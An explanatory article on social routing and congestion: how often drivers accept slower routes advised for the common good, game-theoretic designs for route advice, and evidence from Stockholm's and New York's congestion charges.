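The decline in compliance as detours get longer is harder to see on real roads. In Enschede, detour length had no measurable effect between two and seven minutes, but with 25 drivers the study could only have detected a very large effect. An American field study that Vosough and Roncoli cite found compliance of 42% when the two routes took similar times and 39% when they differed a lot. Their own data, from Helsinki, show a moderate effect. The social routes offered there took 4.6 minutes longer on average, and the ones drivers chose took 3.7 minutes longer, so the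 ones they turned down must have averaged about 5.4 minutes longer.

The length of a detour may matter less to drivers on the road than to survey respondents, because respondents have little other information. A driver can see the queue ahead, knows which junctions are unpleasant, and could not tell a 24-minute trip from a 26-minute one without a clock. But the field samples are too small to rule out that drivers' willingness to take a detour falls as steeply with its length as it does in the surveys.

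### Advice, explanations, norms and money

The Enschede researchers tested four messages in their survey, each on a different group. The first named the route to take, without a reason or travel times. The second, a nudge, put the social route first and stressed its advantages and the alternative's disadvantages. The third gave the share of other travellers who had chosen the social route, and the fourth explained why the choice mattered for traffic as a whole. More people chose the social route with each of the three fuller messages than with the plain one. Leaving out the travel times didn't help, although it meant that people never saw how much longer the detour would take. The field experiment compared only the plain advice and the explanation, and the researchers found no difference between them, but very few drivers took part.

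Mariotte and colleagues found that an explicit advice message worked better than extra information alone. But they used the advice to reduce congestion and the information to reduce emissions, so the difference could be due to the goal. Results on which goals appeal to drivers also conflict. In the Enschede survey, people were more willing to take a detour to ease congestion than to improve safety or cut emissions. In Vosough and Roncoli's survey, safety and emissions appealed more than the vaguer aim of a liveable city, but in their app, liveability appealed more than safety in Helsinki.

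In Vosough and Roncoli's statistical model, telling people that 90% of drivers comply raised the sacrifice they would accept, but telling them 50% or 70% made no clear difference. Compliance on real trips ranged from 31% to 62%, so an accurate message would do little good, and one that claimed 90% would be false, at least at the start.

Payment had the largest effect in that survey, more than twice that of the 90% message. One euro in cash worked as well as points worth two euros. Payment also evened out the differences between the social goals, perhaps because people who are paid care less about the purpose. However, these answers were about hypothetical payments.

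Laboratory experiments support the case for rewards. In *Emergence of cooperative route-choice* (2018), participants chose repeatedly between two roads, and some received recommendations that together would produce the system optimum. Cooperation did not emerge without the recommendations, and it emerged much more efficiently when they came with rewards and penalties. In *Empirical evaluation of drivers' route choice behavioral responses to social navigation* (2014), Djavadian, Hoogendoorn and colleagues gave 25 people a simulated navigation app and, in some rounds, points that could unlock extra features. They also found that people were more willing to cooperate when well informed and well rewarded.

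The Enschede researchers drew the opposite conclusion from Djavadian and colleagues' results. They suggested that incentives might not help much, because compliance in that laboratory was 21 to 28%, no higher than the 31% among unpaid commuters in Enschede. They also point to evidence that a small payment can make people try less hard than no payment at all. That is possible, but the comparison is between people in a laboratory and different people on their way to work. Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence, and in these studies they suggest that payment helps.

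Szep and colleagues instead described the scheme in two ways. Half of their respondents read that they would make sacrifices for other travellers. The other half read that the scheme would shorten everyone's travel times in the long run, including their own. The two versions were about equally popular, but extra travel time put people off less in the second version.

The two schemes also appealed to different people. Respondents who valued caring for others highly, as measured by a standard questionnaire on moral values, were more likely to join the sacrifice scheme. Those who valued fairness highly were more likely to join the collective one, where staying out means benefiting from other people's detours. People who mainly wanted to keep their own travel time short tended to refuse the sacrifice scheme, but were not significantly less likely to join the collective one.

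Szep and colleagues conclude that the collective version would probably last longer because it doesn't depend on altruism. The promise must still be true, as it would be on the two roads if everyone took turns. But someone who signed up and still always drove on A would take 20 minutes instead of an average of 22.5, and the others would find it hard to notice the 50 seconds a day they gained.

### Cooperative people and habitual drivers

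Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how much people care about what others get. In the version used in Enschede, a person divides imaginary money between themselves and an anonymous stranger in six situations. Cooperators try to do well for both, individualists maximise their own share and ignore the stranger's, and competitors try to get as far ahead of the stranger as they can.

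The measure suits traffic because other drivers are strangers who will never return the favour. In the Enschede survey, cooperators were more likely than the others to accept the social route, as were drivers who said they chose their routes deliberately, compared with those who drove from habit. Neither trait predicted behaviour in the field experiment, where the researchers could establish only that some drivers were consistently more willing than others.

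Habit could limit any scheme that works through an app. Of the people Vosough and Roncoli surveyed, 44% relied entirely on their own knowledge of the roads, even though they had volunteered for a study of navigation apps. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information on Driver Route* (2020), people chose repeatedly between two real routes over several days. Information on past travel times made them less inclined to stick with the same road and about 10% more rational in their choices. The study judged rationality by the driver's own trip, though, so such information may only make people better at finding the fastest route.

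Drivers over 50 accepted longer detours than younger drivers, both in Vosough and Roncoli's survey and in the app, and people with a university degree accepted shorter ones. Concern for the environment strongly predicted people's answers in the survey but had no significant effect on what people did.

### Reasons for refusing

The app in Enschede asked drivers after their trips for the main reason for their choice, and 21 of them answered at least once. Those who took the detour mostly said that they wanted to improve traffic. Those who refused gave various reasons. Only three of 13 said the detour took too long, and another three disliked something else about the road. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route, or expected the detour to be congested as well. Several thought that their choice would make no difference.

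None of the drivers said that they didn't want to help. Their answers call for some caution, since it is easier to tell a researcher that the road looked clear than to admit that one couldn't be bothered. Still, some drivers doubted the advice even when following it required no sacrifice. Those who ignored advice to take their usual route mainly said that they were avoiding heavy traffic there.

Drivers who refuse because their usual road is clear may well be right, since leaving a quiet road helps hardly anyone. But if the advice is based on a jam expected in ten minutes, they cannot know that unless the app shows the reason.

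The belief that one driver makes no difference is harder to deal with. On the two roads, one driver who leaves A saves the others 10 minutes in total, but none of them gains more than two seconds, so neither they nor the driver who left will notice the difference. In Enschede, the doubters were right even about the total effect, because 28 people spread over several roads and five weeks could not change the traffic.

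Some drivers also avoid unfamiliar roads. In interviews with 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, many preferred familiar routes unless they were in a hurry, and some left a recommended route because it seemed unsuitable for driving or didn't account for local conditions. These were ordinary recommendations, meant to help the driver. Drivers can object to a social route for the same reasons, and also because it is slower.

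### From volunteers to a whole city

Most of these people volunteered for a study of cooperative driving, so they are probably more cooperative than average. Szep and colleagues avoided this problem by using a representative panel, but they measured only intentions. The same is true of a poll of 500 motoring club members described in TU Delft's *How do Royal Dutch Touring Club ANWB panellists feel about social routing*. Six in ten were willing to drive a slightly longer route, while some of the others objected that the extra kilometres would harm the environment.

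The largest test on real roads took place in Amsterdam in 2015. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a navigation app that almost 20,000 people used at least once. The app tracked the spare capacity on each route and the advice it had already given, and spread its users over several roads. It gave some of them a route up to three minutes slower than the fastest. Drivers followed the advice fully or substantially on about half of the 15,577 trips that the researchers could evaluate.

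Most of the advice presumably inconvenienced drivers little or not at all, so this compliance rate doesn't measure how often they would accept a slower route. Some of the drivers who complied may also have been planning to go that way already. On trips to concerts and other events, drivers complied 47% of the time, but only 28% of users said that the app had made them choose another route.

The researchers could not detect any effect on traffic. Users turned on turn-by-turn navigation for only about 12% of trips, and even on the busiest days, with more than 3,000 trips, there were few users on any one road at rush hour. Normal day-to-day variation in traffic was far larger than any effect so few drivers could have had, and congestion was already rising as the economy recovered.

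In a computer model, the app prevented 21 to 31% of all delay when 90% of drivers used it, and 2.4 to 3.4% when 10% did. But the model assumes that every user follows the advice, twice the rate in the trial. It also assumes that other drivers choose routes based on average travel times from the past two months, so much of the gain may come from better information instead of from drivers taking slower routes.

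In the two-road example, advising drivers to take B achieves nothing unless more than 200 follow the advice, because drivers who choose for themselves otherwise undo the gain. If the planner asks 300 of the 600 drivers and 31% agree, as in Enschede, only 93 would comply, too few to make a difference.

The planner could ask all 600 instead. At Helsinki's rate of 47%, 282 would take B, giving 97% of the possible saving. At Amsterdam's 62%, 372 would take it, and about half of the saving would be lost because B would be too full. The planner therefore has to know the compliance rate quite accurately, and some routing algorithms are designed to estimate it as they run.

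Volunteers can make a difference more easily in real networks than in this example. If only 250 drivers used the two roads, selfish drivers would all take A. Nobody would fill the gap left by a driver who volunteered to take B, so even the first volunteer would help. A city has many such roads. Essen (2018) simulated a large real network in *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* and found that about 30% of travellers need to be willing to take a detour to achieve half of the possible saving. The rate in Enschede was similar, but it was the share of trips on which people agreed, not the share of people who would always agree.

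The Enschede experiment ended after five weeks, and people's response to traffic information changes with practice, so it is uncertain how long any of this would last. In July 2026, *Management Science* published *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, a laboratory experiment on whether telling people how congested each road has been helps. When everyone had this information, traffic was less efficient at first but more efficient in the long run. According to simulations by Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*, the early loss occurs because people switch to the road that was better last time, which creates a new jam if too many do so. In their six-driver game, the best split is also an equilibrium, so it tests whether people can coordinate, not whether they will make sacrifices. But it shows that a short trial can get the direction of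 the long-term effect wrong.

Willing drivers might also tire of taking detours, particularly if few others join them. In Essen's simulation, the fewer people comply, the longer the detours the rest must take to compensate. Szep and colleagues' respondents were less willing to join when detours were longer and when fewer others took part, so if some drivers leave a scheme, more could follow.

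## Designing recommendations that drivers will follow

A planner who can't force drivers onto a slower road can limit requests to small sacrifices, give advice that is in drivers' own interest given what they know, or ask more drivers than necessary because some will refuse. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of each approach, mostly assuming that a single planner advises everybody.

### Limiting the sacrifice

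Jahn and colleagues proposed minimising total travel time without using any route much longer than the shortest one. They call the result a constrained system optimum:

minimise Σ xₑ·tₑ(xₑ), using only routes P for which ℓ(P) ≤ φ·L

Here xₑ is the traffic on road e and tₑ is its travel time, so the sum is everyone's total travel time. ℓ(P) is the length of route P, and L is the length of the shortest route between the same two places. The planner chooses the cap φ. A cap of 1.02 allows routes up to 2% longer than the shortest.

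The calculation needs lengths that stay fixed, so it can't use actual travel times, which change as the planner moves traffic. Jahn and colleagues first tried travel times on empty roads, with poor results. In the two-road example, for instance, road A takes 10 minutes when empty and road B takes 20, so any cap below 2 rules out B and puts all 600 drivers on A, where the trip then takes 30 minutes. In a model of Neukölln, a district of Berlin, caps below 1.4 produced more total travel time than letting drivers choose their own routes.

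The researchers then switched to travel times at the user equilibrium. Selfish drivers use only routes that are shortest by this measure, so the equilibrium itself always satisfies the cap, and the best pattern within the cap can't be worse. Schulz (2006), in *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, later gave theoretical support for this choice. In Neukölln, a cap of 1.02 achieved about two thirds of the possible saving:

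| Neukölln | User equilibrium | Cap of 1.02 | System optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total travel time (model units) | 2,903 | 2,732 | 2,653 |
| Share of possible saving | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Drivers over 10% slower than the fastest route for their trip | none | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Drivers over 10% slower than at equilibrium | none | 0.3% | 4.6% |

Across Berlin's whole road network, the same cap achieved 61% of the saving. These figures assume that every driver uses the system and obeys it.

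Drivers can still lose more than 2% under a 2% cap, because the cap applies to travel times at equilibrium and actual times differ once the planner has rearranged the traffic. In Neukölln, one driver in a hundred still took at least 30% longer than the fastest driver making the same trip, and in Friedrichshain the figure was about 65%. The cap has no effect in the two-road example. Both roads take 23.3 minutes at equilibrium, so any cap allows both, and the planner can still send 300 drivers down B at a sacrifice of five minutes each.

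A limit on the actual sacrifice would be closer to how drivers decide. In a boundedly rational user equilibrium, no driver could save more than a tolerance ε by changing route:

t(r) ≤ t(fastest route) + ε, for every route r in use

*Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium* (2014) traces the idea to Mahmassani and Chang, who in 1987 called the range of acceptable travel costs an "indifference band".

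If drivers on the two roads tolerate a sacrifice of two minutes, the planner can put 360 drivers (60%) on A and 240 on B. The trips then take 22 and 24 minutes, with an average of 22.8. This achieves 64% of the possible saving with 40% of the full sacrifice. For any tolerance ε up to five minutes, the share of the saving is 1 − (1 − ε/5)², so one minute gives 36% and three minutes give 84%.

Tolerance alone doesn't reduce congestion. Drivers who ignore differences of up to two minutes could settle on any split with between 360 and 440 drivers on A. With 440 on A, the average trip takes 24.1 minutes, which is worse than if everyone had insisted on the fastest road. Somebody still has to steer drivers towards the better end of the range. A planner who knew each person's tolerance could do better still by sending the most tolerant drivers down B every day, but that would penalise them for being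 tolerant.

### Private advice when road conditions vary

Another approach requires no tolerance. It uses the correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann described in 1974. A mediator draws a plan from a lottery whose odds everyone knows and tells each player only their own part. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having seen their own instruction, expects to gain by disobeying it while the others follow theirs.

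Applied to traffic, this condition is the obedience constraint. Wang and Anastasopoulos write it in a form that also allows for some tolerance:

E[t(r) − t(q) | told to take r] ≤ ε, for every alternative route q

The left side is the time a driver told to take r expects to save by taking q instead. If ε is zero, following the advice must be at least as good as ignoring it.

When road conditions never change, private advice with zero tolerance can't improve on selfish routing in the two-road example. If the planner varies the share a of drivers on A at random, drivers told to take A will obey only if the average of a(a − 2/3) is zero or less, and drivers told to take B will obey only if the average of (1 − a)(2/3 − a) is zero or less. If both conditions hold, a third of the first expression plus two thirds of the second must also average zero or less. That sum equals (a − 2/3)², which is never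 negative, so a must always be 2/3, the user equilibrium.

The planner therefore has to know something that the drivers don't. Suppose an accident adds 30 minutes to road A on one day in four, and only the planner can see whether it has happened. The best plan is to send everyone to B on accident days, when B then takes 30 minutes, and to use the even split on clear days. The planner announces this policy, and each morning tells each driver only which road to take. On clear days, it picks the drivers who get A at random.

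A driver told to take A can infer that there has been no accident, and gladly obeys. A driver told to take B can't be sure. Eight typical days include two with an accident, when everyone is told to take B, and six clear days. This driver is told to take B on three of the clear days, so on five days in total. On the three clear days, B takes 25 minutes and A would have taken 20. On the two accident days, B takes 30 minutes and A would have taken 40. Over the five days, B averages 27 minutes and A would have averaged 28, so it is better to obey.

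| What drivers know | Average trip on clear days | Average trip on accident days | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how often accidents happen | 22.7 minutes | 35.2 minutes | 25.8 minutes |
| Whether there is an accident today | 23.3 minutes | 30.0 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Only their own advice and the policy | 22.5 minutes | 30.0 minutes | 24.4 minutes |

Private advice achieves the system optimum every day, and no driver has to act against their own interest as far as they can judge it. Following the advice is also faster on average than always taking the same route. A single driver who ignored it would average 25 minutes by always taking A, or 26.3 minutes by always taking B.

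This policy would fail if accidents happened on fewer than one day in five, because too many of the days when drivers were told to take B would be clear, and they would do better to try A. The planner would then have to send fewer people to B on clear days and accept part of the saving. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) found the same pattern for two roads with straight-line delays: the more conditions vary, the easier it is for the planner to achieve the optimum. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) extended the analysis to a wider class of networks and worked out exactly when advice can achieve the optimum in them. It requires the advice to be fair, meaning that everyone making the same trip has the same chance of each recommendation.

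They also prove a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in game theory. The planner could send more elaborate messages, such as partial traffic reports, but the driver would still respond by choosing a road, so recommending a road that the driver will want to take works just as well.

A roadside sign can't replace private advice. Everyone who reads it has the same information, so drivers will split between the two roads only if they expect both to take equally long. The planner needs some drivers to take a road that is slower today, and they will do so willingly only if they know less than the planner does.

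The same technique could also help protect a residential street from excess traffic. Wu and Amin (2019), in *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, design a deliberately imprecise signal to limit how far traffic on one of two routes exceeds a threshold. Zhu and Savla (2020), in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, consider how to choose the best policy when only some drivers receive messages.

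All of this depends on drivers not finding out what the roads are like today. On a clear day, the 300 drivers told to take B could each save five minutes on A. They could learn this from a live traffic map, or from a colleague who had been told to take A, since the planner never recommends A after an accident. Once 100 of the 300 have switched, both roads take 23.3 minutes and the overall average returns to 25.0, the same as if the planner had told everyone the road conditions. Many drivers already have live traffic maps on their phones, so a city probably could not keep this advantage on ordinary commuter roads.

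### Predicting who will comply

If some drivers won't follow a recommendation, a planner can send it to more drivers than need to move. In the two-road example, reaching the optimum means moving 100 of the 600 drivers, or one sixth, from A to B. If 31% comply, as in the Enschede experiment, the planner has to ask 323 drivers, about 54% of the total, and hope that everybody else stays on their current road. The number to ask depends on the compliance rate, so predicting how drivers will respond is useful.

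Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, do this in three steps:

1. They calculate the system optimum as if everyone would obey, and from it the ideal number of cars on each road.
2. They train a model on past recommendations and on whether drivers followed them. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses features such as origin, destination and route length to estimate the probability that a driver will follow a given recommendation. They assume that a driver who refuses is equally likely to take any of the other routes.
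3. They choose one recommendation for each driver so that the expected number of cars on each road is as close as possible to the ideal.

The third step solves

minimise Σₑ | Lₑ − Σₙ Pr(driver n uses road e, given the advice to n) |

where Lₑ is the ideal number of cars on road e.

Bang and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers in a grid of 16 junctions, with 200 days of data. The model was 86% accurate in predicting compliance, and total travel time was 2% higher than with perfect obedience. But assuming that every driver would obey gave results only 0.2% worse than using the trained model. Even knowing each driver's exact probability of complying would have saved only another 0.1%. They expect the model to have a larger advantage in more complex networks and with more varied drivers.

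Low compliance would probably increase the advantage too. The simulation gave drivers a penalty just for ignoring a recommendation, which may have made them easier to guide than real commuters. On the two roads, a naive planner would ask only the 100 drivers who need to move. If 31% complied, only 31 would move, giving about half of the possible saving even if nobody else reacted.

The random forest learns from past data and then stays fixed. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, simulate an evacuation in which the planner learns as it goes, and in which bad advice makes people less likely to follow the next recommendation. The probability that a traveller complies is

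1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = −0.2 − 2.0·(extra time) + 1.1·(familiarity) + 1.0·(past performance) − 0.7·(congestion)

Extra time is measured in quarters of an hour, and familiarity and past performance range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose these coefficients for the simulation and did not measure them on real people. For an uncongested route with a familiarity of 0.5 and a past performance of 0.6, 72% of simulated drivers comply if it takes no longer than their usual route, 57% if it takes five minutes longer, and 26% if it takes 15 minutes longer.

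The planner doesn't know the coefficients. Every 15 minutes it goes through the same cycle:

1. It divides the departing travellers among the available routes, using its current estimates.
2. The travellers either follow the advice or take their usual route.
3. The planner counts how many complied. It keeps 3,000 guesses about the coefficients and gives more weight to those that predicted the counts well. It also updates its estimate of whether an incident has slowed a critical road.
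4. It updates a performance score for each group of travellers. The new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the share of recent detours that took at most 5% longer than the usual route.

The planner learns nothing about compliance when it recommends the usual route, because travellers who trust the advice and travellers who ignore it take the same route. It has to recommend a detour to some travellers to find out whether they will follow its advice.

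Each recommendation affects later traffic, later compliance and what the planner can learn, so choosing the best advice for the current 15 minutes can be a mistake. Guo and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which improves decisions by trial and error, to train a policy in advance on simulated evacuations. They tested it on part of the highway network of eastern Massachusetts, where everyone's usual route included the same vulnerable road.

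The trained policy's cost was 5.3% lower than that of the best rule that considered only current departures, even though that rule knew the true coefficients. The cost's penalty for people still on the road after three hours accounts for 70% of this difference. Updating the estimates during the evacuation reduced the cost by about 3%, but the updates covered road conditions and past performance as well as compliance. Telling a short-sighted planner the true coefficients reduced its cost by only 0.7%. With no guidance, the cost was eight times as high as under the trained policy. In both simulations, then, knowing more precisely who would comply mattered much less than giving sensible advice.

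Bang and colleagues' planner assumes that drivers who refuse a recommendation will pick another route at random, and Guo and colleagues' assumes they will take their usual one. Neither accounts for drivers who notice that a road has cleared and move onto it. That may be reasonable in an evacuation, which happens once, but not on a daily commute, where drivers have months to notice.

### When several platforms give advice

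Wang and Anastasopoulos also apply the obedience constraint to their model of rival navigation platforms. They call an outcome a fragmented obedient equilibrium if no platform can reduce its own users' total travel time within that constraint, given what the other platforms do.

Even platforms whose users always obey would not reach the system optimum on the two roads. A platform with a quarter of the drivers has a reason to count the delay that its users cause one another, but not the delay they cause everyone else. In effect it gives the externality a weight of one quarter, as in the formula for partial weights on the social good. For platforms of equal size the results are:

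| Number of platforms | Drivers on A / on B | Travel time sacrifice on B | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 / 300 | 5.0 minutes | 100% |
| 2 | 333 / 267 | 3.3 minutes | 89% |
| 4 | 360 / 240 | 2.0 minutes | 64% |
| 8 | 378 / 222 | 1.1 minutes | 40% |

Four platforms with perfectly obedient users do no better than a single planner whose users tolerate only two minutes.

Wang and Anastasopoulos combine both limits in a version of Braess's network. At the optimum, the average trip takes 1.25 units of time, but each driver could save 0.25 by using the shortcut. With a tolerance of 0.05, drivers' unwillingness to give up this saving keeps travel time 14.4% above the optimum whether there are two, four or eight platforms, and a single platform would do no better.

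With a tolerance of 0.25, a single platform can reach the optimum and two come close to it. Four platforms remain 5.6% above it and eight remain 11.1% above. These gaps persist even if drivers obey every recommendation, so the remaining obstacle is rivalry between platforms. These results come from one small network, and the researchers don't claim that more platforms always make traffic worse.

In the model, people can't change platform. If they could, an app that always showed the fastest road would presumably attract users from apps that sometimes asked them to take a slower one for the benefit of others. But platforms interact every day, which could help them cooperate. Wang and Anastasopoulos cite *When competition helps* (2025), in which Geffner and colleagues show that good outcomes can last in repeated routing games if planners and users respond to those who deviate.

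### Whether the advice stays credible

Private advice can work even when drivers know the method behind it. Cianfanelli and colleagues assume that all drivers know the policy and how often the roads are bad, so a suspicious driver could compare 27 minutes with 28 and see that obeying is better. Only today's road conditions and the advice given to other drivers have to stay secret.

But the planner must also keep to the announced policy, and may be tempted not to. Suppose accidents happen on one day in ten, but the planner claims one in four and continues to split drivers evenly on clear days. When a driver is told to take B, the chance of an accident on A is only 18%, not the 40% implied by the planner's claim, and the driver would save more than two minutes on average by taking A. The deception might work for a few weeks, but commuters hear about accidents on their own road, and some would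 notice that there were fewer than the planner claimed.

An honest planner could lose drivers' trust as well. On three of every five days when drivers are told to take B, A would have been faster, and they may learn this afterwards. A driver who thinks in averages will accept those days because taking B avoids the accidents on the other two, but real drivers may just remember that the app was wrong. Guo and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people may rely less on guidance after poor recommendations, and their performance score works this way. For someone who usually takes A, every clear day on B would count as a failure and the score would drift towards 0.4, so compliance would fall even though the advice was sound on average.

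Some drivers in Enschede refused because their usual road looked clear, so giving reasons would normally help. But a planner using private advice can't give reasons. If it announced accidents when they happened, drivers would infer from its silence on other days that A was clear. A planner that keeps the sacrifice to two minutes can show drivers both travel times and still expect the tolerant ones to take the slower road.

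## Tolls, rewards and taking turns

Many drivers won't give up five minutes just because an app asks them to, and private advice stops working once they can see that the other road is clear. A city that wants the full saving in travel time can instead charge for the faster road, pay people to take the slower one, or give everybody a turn on each.

### A toll equal to the delay

Drivers compare only travel times and ignore x·t′, the delay they impose on others, so the city can charge for it:

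toll = x·t′, with x and t′ measured at the system optimum

At the even split, the toll is equivalent to 10 minutes on road A and 5 on road B. A driver who counts the toll as time then faces 20 + 10 = 30 minutes on A and 25 + 5 = 30 on B, and gains nothing by switching, even if they know the exact conditions on both roads. The toll therefore requires neither altruism from drivers nor secrecy. Economists call it a marginal-cost toll, or a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

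The city has to measure the delay at the right traffic level, though. At the user equilibrium, a driver on A delays the others by 13.3 minutes and a driver on B by 3.3. If the city fixed its tolls at those amounts, 400 drivers would take B and the average trip would take 23.3 minutes, the same as with no toll. A city that doesn't know the optimum in advance therefore has to adjust its tolls as traffic shifts.

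If all 600 people have to drive, only the difference between the tolls matters, so charging the equivalent of 5 minutes on A and nothing on B also produces the even split. The full tolls matter when people can take a train or stay at home, because someone who joins road A at the optimum delays the other drivers by 10 minutes in total, and should drive only if the trip is worth that much to them. Full tolls also prevent the induced demand that can cancel out the gain from better routing. Time and toll together now come to the equivalent of 30 minutes per trip, up from 23.3, so driving is less attractive even though the roads are faster.

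### Who ends up better off

To charge these tolls, the city has to convert minutes into money. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate of $17.09 an hour for time lost to congestion in New York. It considers this low, because the city's minimum wage is $16.50 and people who drive into Manhattan generally earn much more. At a convenient $18 an hour, or 30 cents a minute, the toll is $3 on A and $1.50 on B.

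If every driver values time at that rate, all 600 are $2 worse off at first, because each spends the equivalent of 30 minutes instead of 23.3. The city collects $1,350 every morning. If it returns an equal share to everyone, each driver gets $2.25 back and ends up 25 cents ahead, which is the value of the 50 seconds saved on the average trip. If the city spent the money on something the drivers didn't want, they would be worse off than they were before the toll.

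The result changes when people value time differently. Suppose a minute is worth 50 cents to half the drivers and 10 cents to the other half, and the city charges $1.50 on A and nothing on B. The first group will pay to save five minutes and the second won't, so the roads still divide evenly, but the same people now drive on the slow road every day. Compared with the user equilibrium, each driver's daily gain or loss is:

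| Scheme | A minute is worth 50 cents | A minute is worth 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Toll, with the revenue spent elsewhere | gains 17 cents | loses 17 cents |
| Toll, with the revenue shared equally | gains 92 cents | gains 58 cents |
| Taking turns, with no toll | gains 42 cents | gains 8 cents |

With the revenue shared out, the toll produces three times the total gain of taking turns, because the fast road goes to the people who will pay most for it. But someone may refuse to pay $1.50 because they are in no hurry or because they have little money, and a toll does not distinguish between the two. A cleaner who will lose pay for arriving late may take B while a lawyer with a free morning takes A. This is the main equity objection to tolls. Sharing the revenue partly answers the objection, since both groups are then better off, but the cleaner is still on the slower road.

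### Stockholm before and after its charge

No city charges a separate marginal-cost toll on every road. Stockholm instead put a ring of 18 toll points on the main roads into and out of its inner city, initially for a seven-month trial that began in January 2006. As Eliasson (2014) explains in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, drivers paid €1 to €2 per crossing, depending on the time of day, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%.

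Just before the trial, only 34% of people expected to vote for a permanent charge, Eliasson told TransportXtra, a transport news site. When the trial ended, traffic returned almost to its old level. By the vote in September 2006, people had seen their city both with and without the charge, and 53% voted to keep it. The charge returned in August 2007, and support later passed two thirds. The liberal and conservative parties that had opposed it eventually agreed to increase it.

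Self-interest explains the vote less well than it might seem to. Eliasson notes that people who live inside the ring pay more on average than people outside it. They also save less time, because most congestion is inbound in the morning and outbound in the afternoon. About two thirds of the city's residents live inside the ring. Some surrounding municipalities held their own non-binding referendums, and the combined vote, including the city's, went against the charge. But the only municipalities that held them were ones where polls already showed a majority against it.

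Experience of the charge seems to have changed people's minds. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compares Stockholm with two other cities where attitudes had been similar before Stockholm's charge began. Support in Stockholm was later much higher, even after the researchers allowed for other influences on opinion. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, but its voters rejected it in a consultative referendum. According to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, support rose in both Stockholm and Gothenburg after the charges began, then fell slightly after the authorities revised them.

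### New York's first twenty months

In the 1950s, the economist William Vickrey first proposed charging drivers in Manhattan. New York began charging them in January 2025, after the state governor had paused the plan and cut the toll from $15 to $9. Passenger cars pay once a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, and the toll is 75% lower at night. Taxis pay 75 cents per trip and ride-hailing cars pay $1.50.

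*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful estimate of the effect. It uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a combination of other large American cities, weighted to match how New York's traffic would have developed without the toll. Speeds in the zone were 11% higher than in that comparison. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards, which suggests that some drivers came back once they noticed the faster streets. Google's rerouting experiment, which two of the same researchers worked on, raised speeds by only 0.35% on the roads it affected. The two areas aren't directly comparable, but a toll can reduce the number of cars, which a navigation app can't do by rerouting them.

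Roads outside the zone became faster too. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least four fifths of the drivers were travelling to or from the zone, and trips that never entered it became 0.4 to 1.9% faster. Cook and colleagues found little sign that the toll had pushed traffic into other neighbourhoods, which critics had expected, and the gains reached both poor and rich neighbourhoods. In an earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), they estimated that drivers as a group gained at least $14.3 million a week before the city returned any revenue. On the two roads, by contrast, all drivers lose until they get the money back. New York's result is better because most trips in the region benefit from the toll without being charged.

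Other measures of speed give different results. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the authority that runs the subway and collects the toll, puts weekday speeds in the zone 4% above 2024. It also reports 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year, a drop of 11%. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public data, reports that the city's measure of yellow taxi speeds has fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in the city's open records. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The taxi and MTA figures show changes over time, while Cook and colleagues estimate the toll's own effect, and traffic could have become even slower without it.

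The newest counts show no rebound. From March to mid-September 2026, weekday entries were 3.4% below the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while those by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2% and now make up more than a third of the total. This points to a weakness in the toll's design, because a taxi delays the cars behind it as much as a private car does but is charged a toll of 75 cents per trip. The toll for private cars is due to reach $12 in 2028.

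The evidence on pollution is less favourable to the toll. The MTA's press release cites a Cornell study that found a 22% fall in fine particles in the zone, but Cook and colleagues detected no effect. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department concluded the charge had not changed citywide air quality. The department also found no extra pollution near the highways that drivers might use to avoid the toll.

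New Yorkers have warmed to the charge less clearly than people in Stockholm did. In December 2024, Siena College pollsters asked voters whether they supported introducing the $9 toll (NY1, 2025). From March 2025, they asked whether it should remain or end. Streetsblog NYC (2025) treats the May result as evidence of rising support, but support had slipped a little by June (Siena College, 2025). Quinnipiac University (2025) found a majority of city voters against the toll, while in the same month Siena found that more of them wanted to keep it than end it.

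| Date | Pollster and voters | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Siena, New York State | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 | Siena, New York City | 42% | 35% |
| March 2025 | Quinnipiac, New York City | 41% | 54% |
| May 2025 | Siena, New York State | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | Siena, New York State | 37% | 44% |

Question wording probably explains some of these differences. In Quinnipiac's poll, 54% opposed the toll, but only 45% approved of President Trump's attempt to end it. Party loyalty also matters. In June, Democrats wanted to keep the toll by 51% to 30%, while three quarters of Republicans wanted to scrap it.

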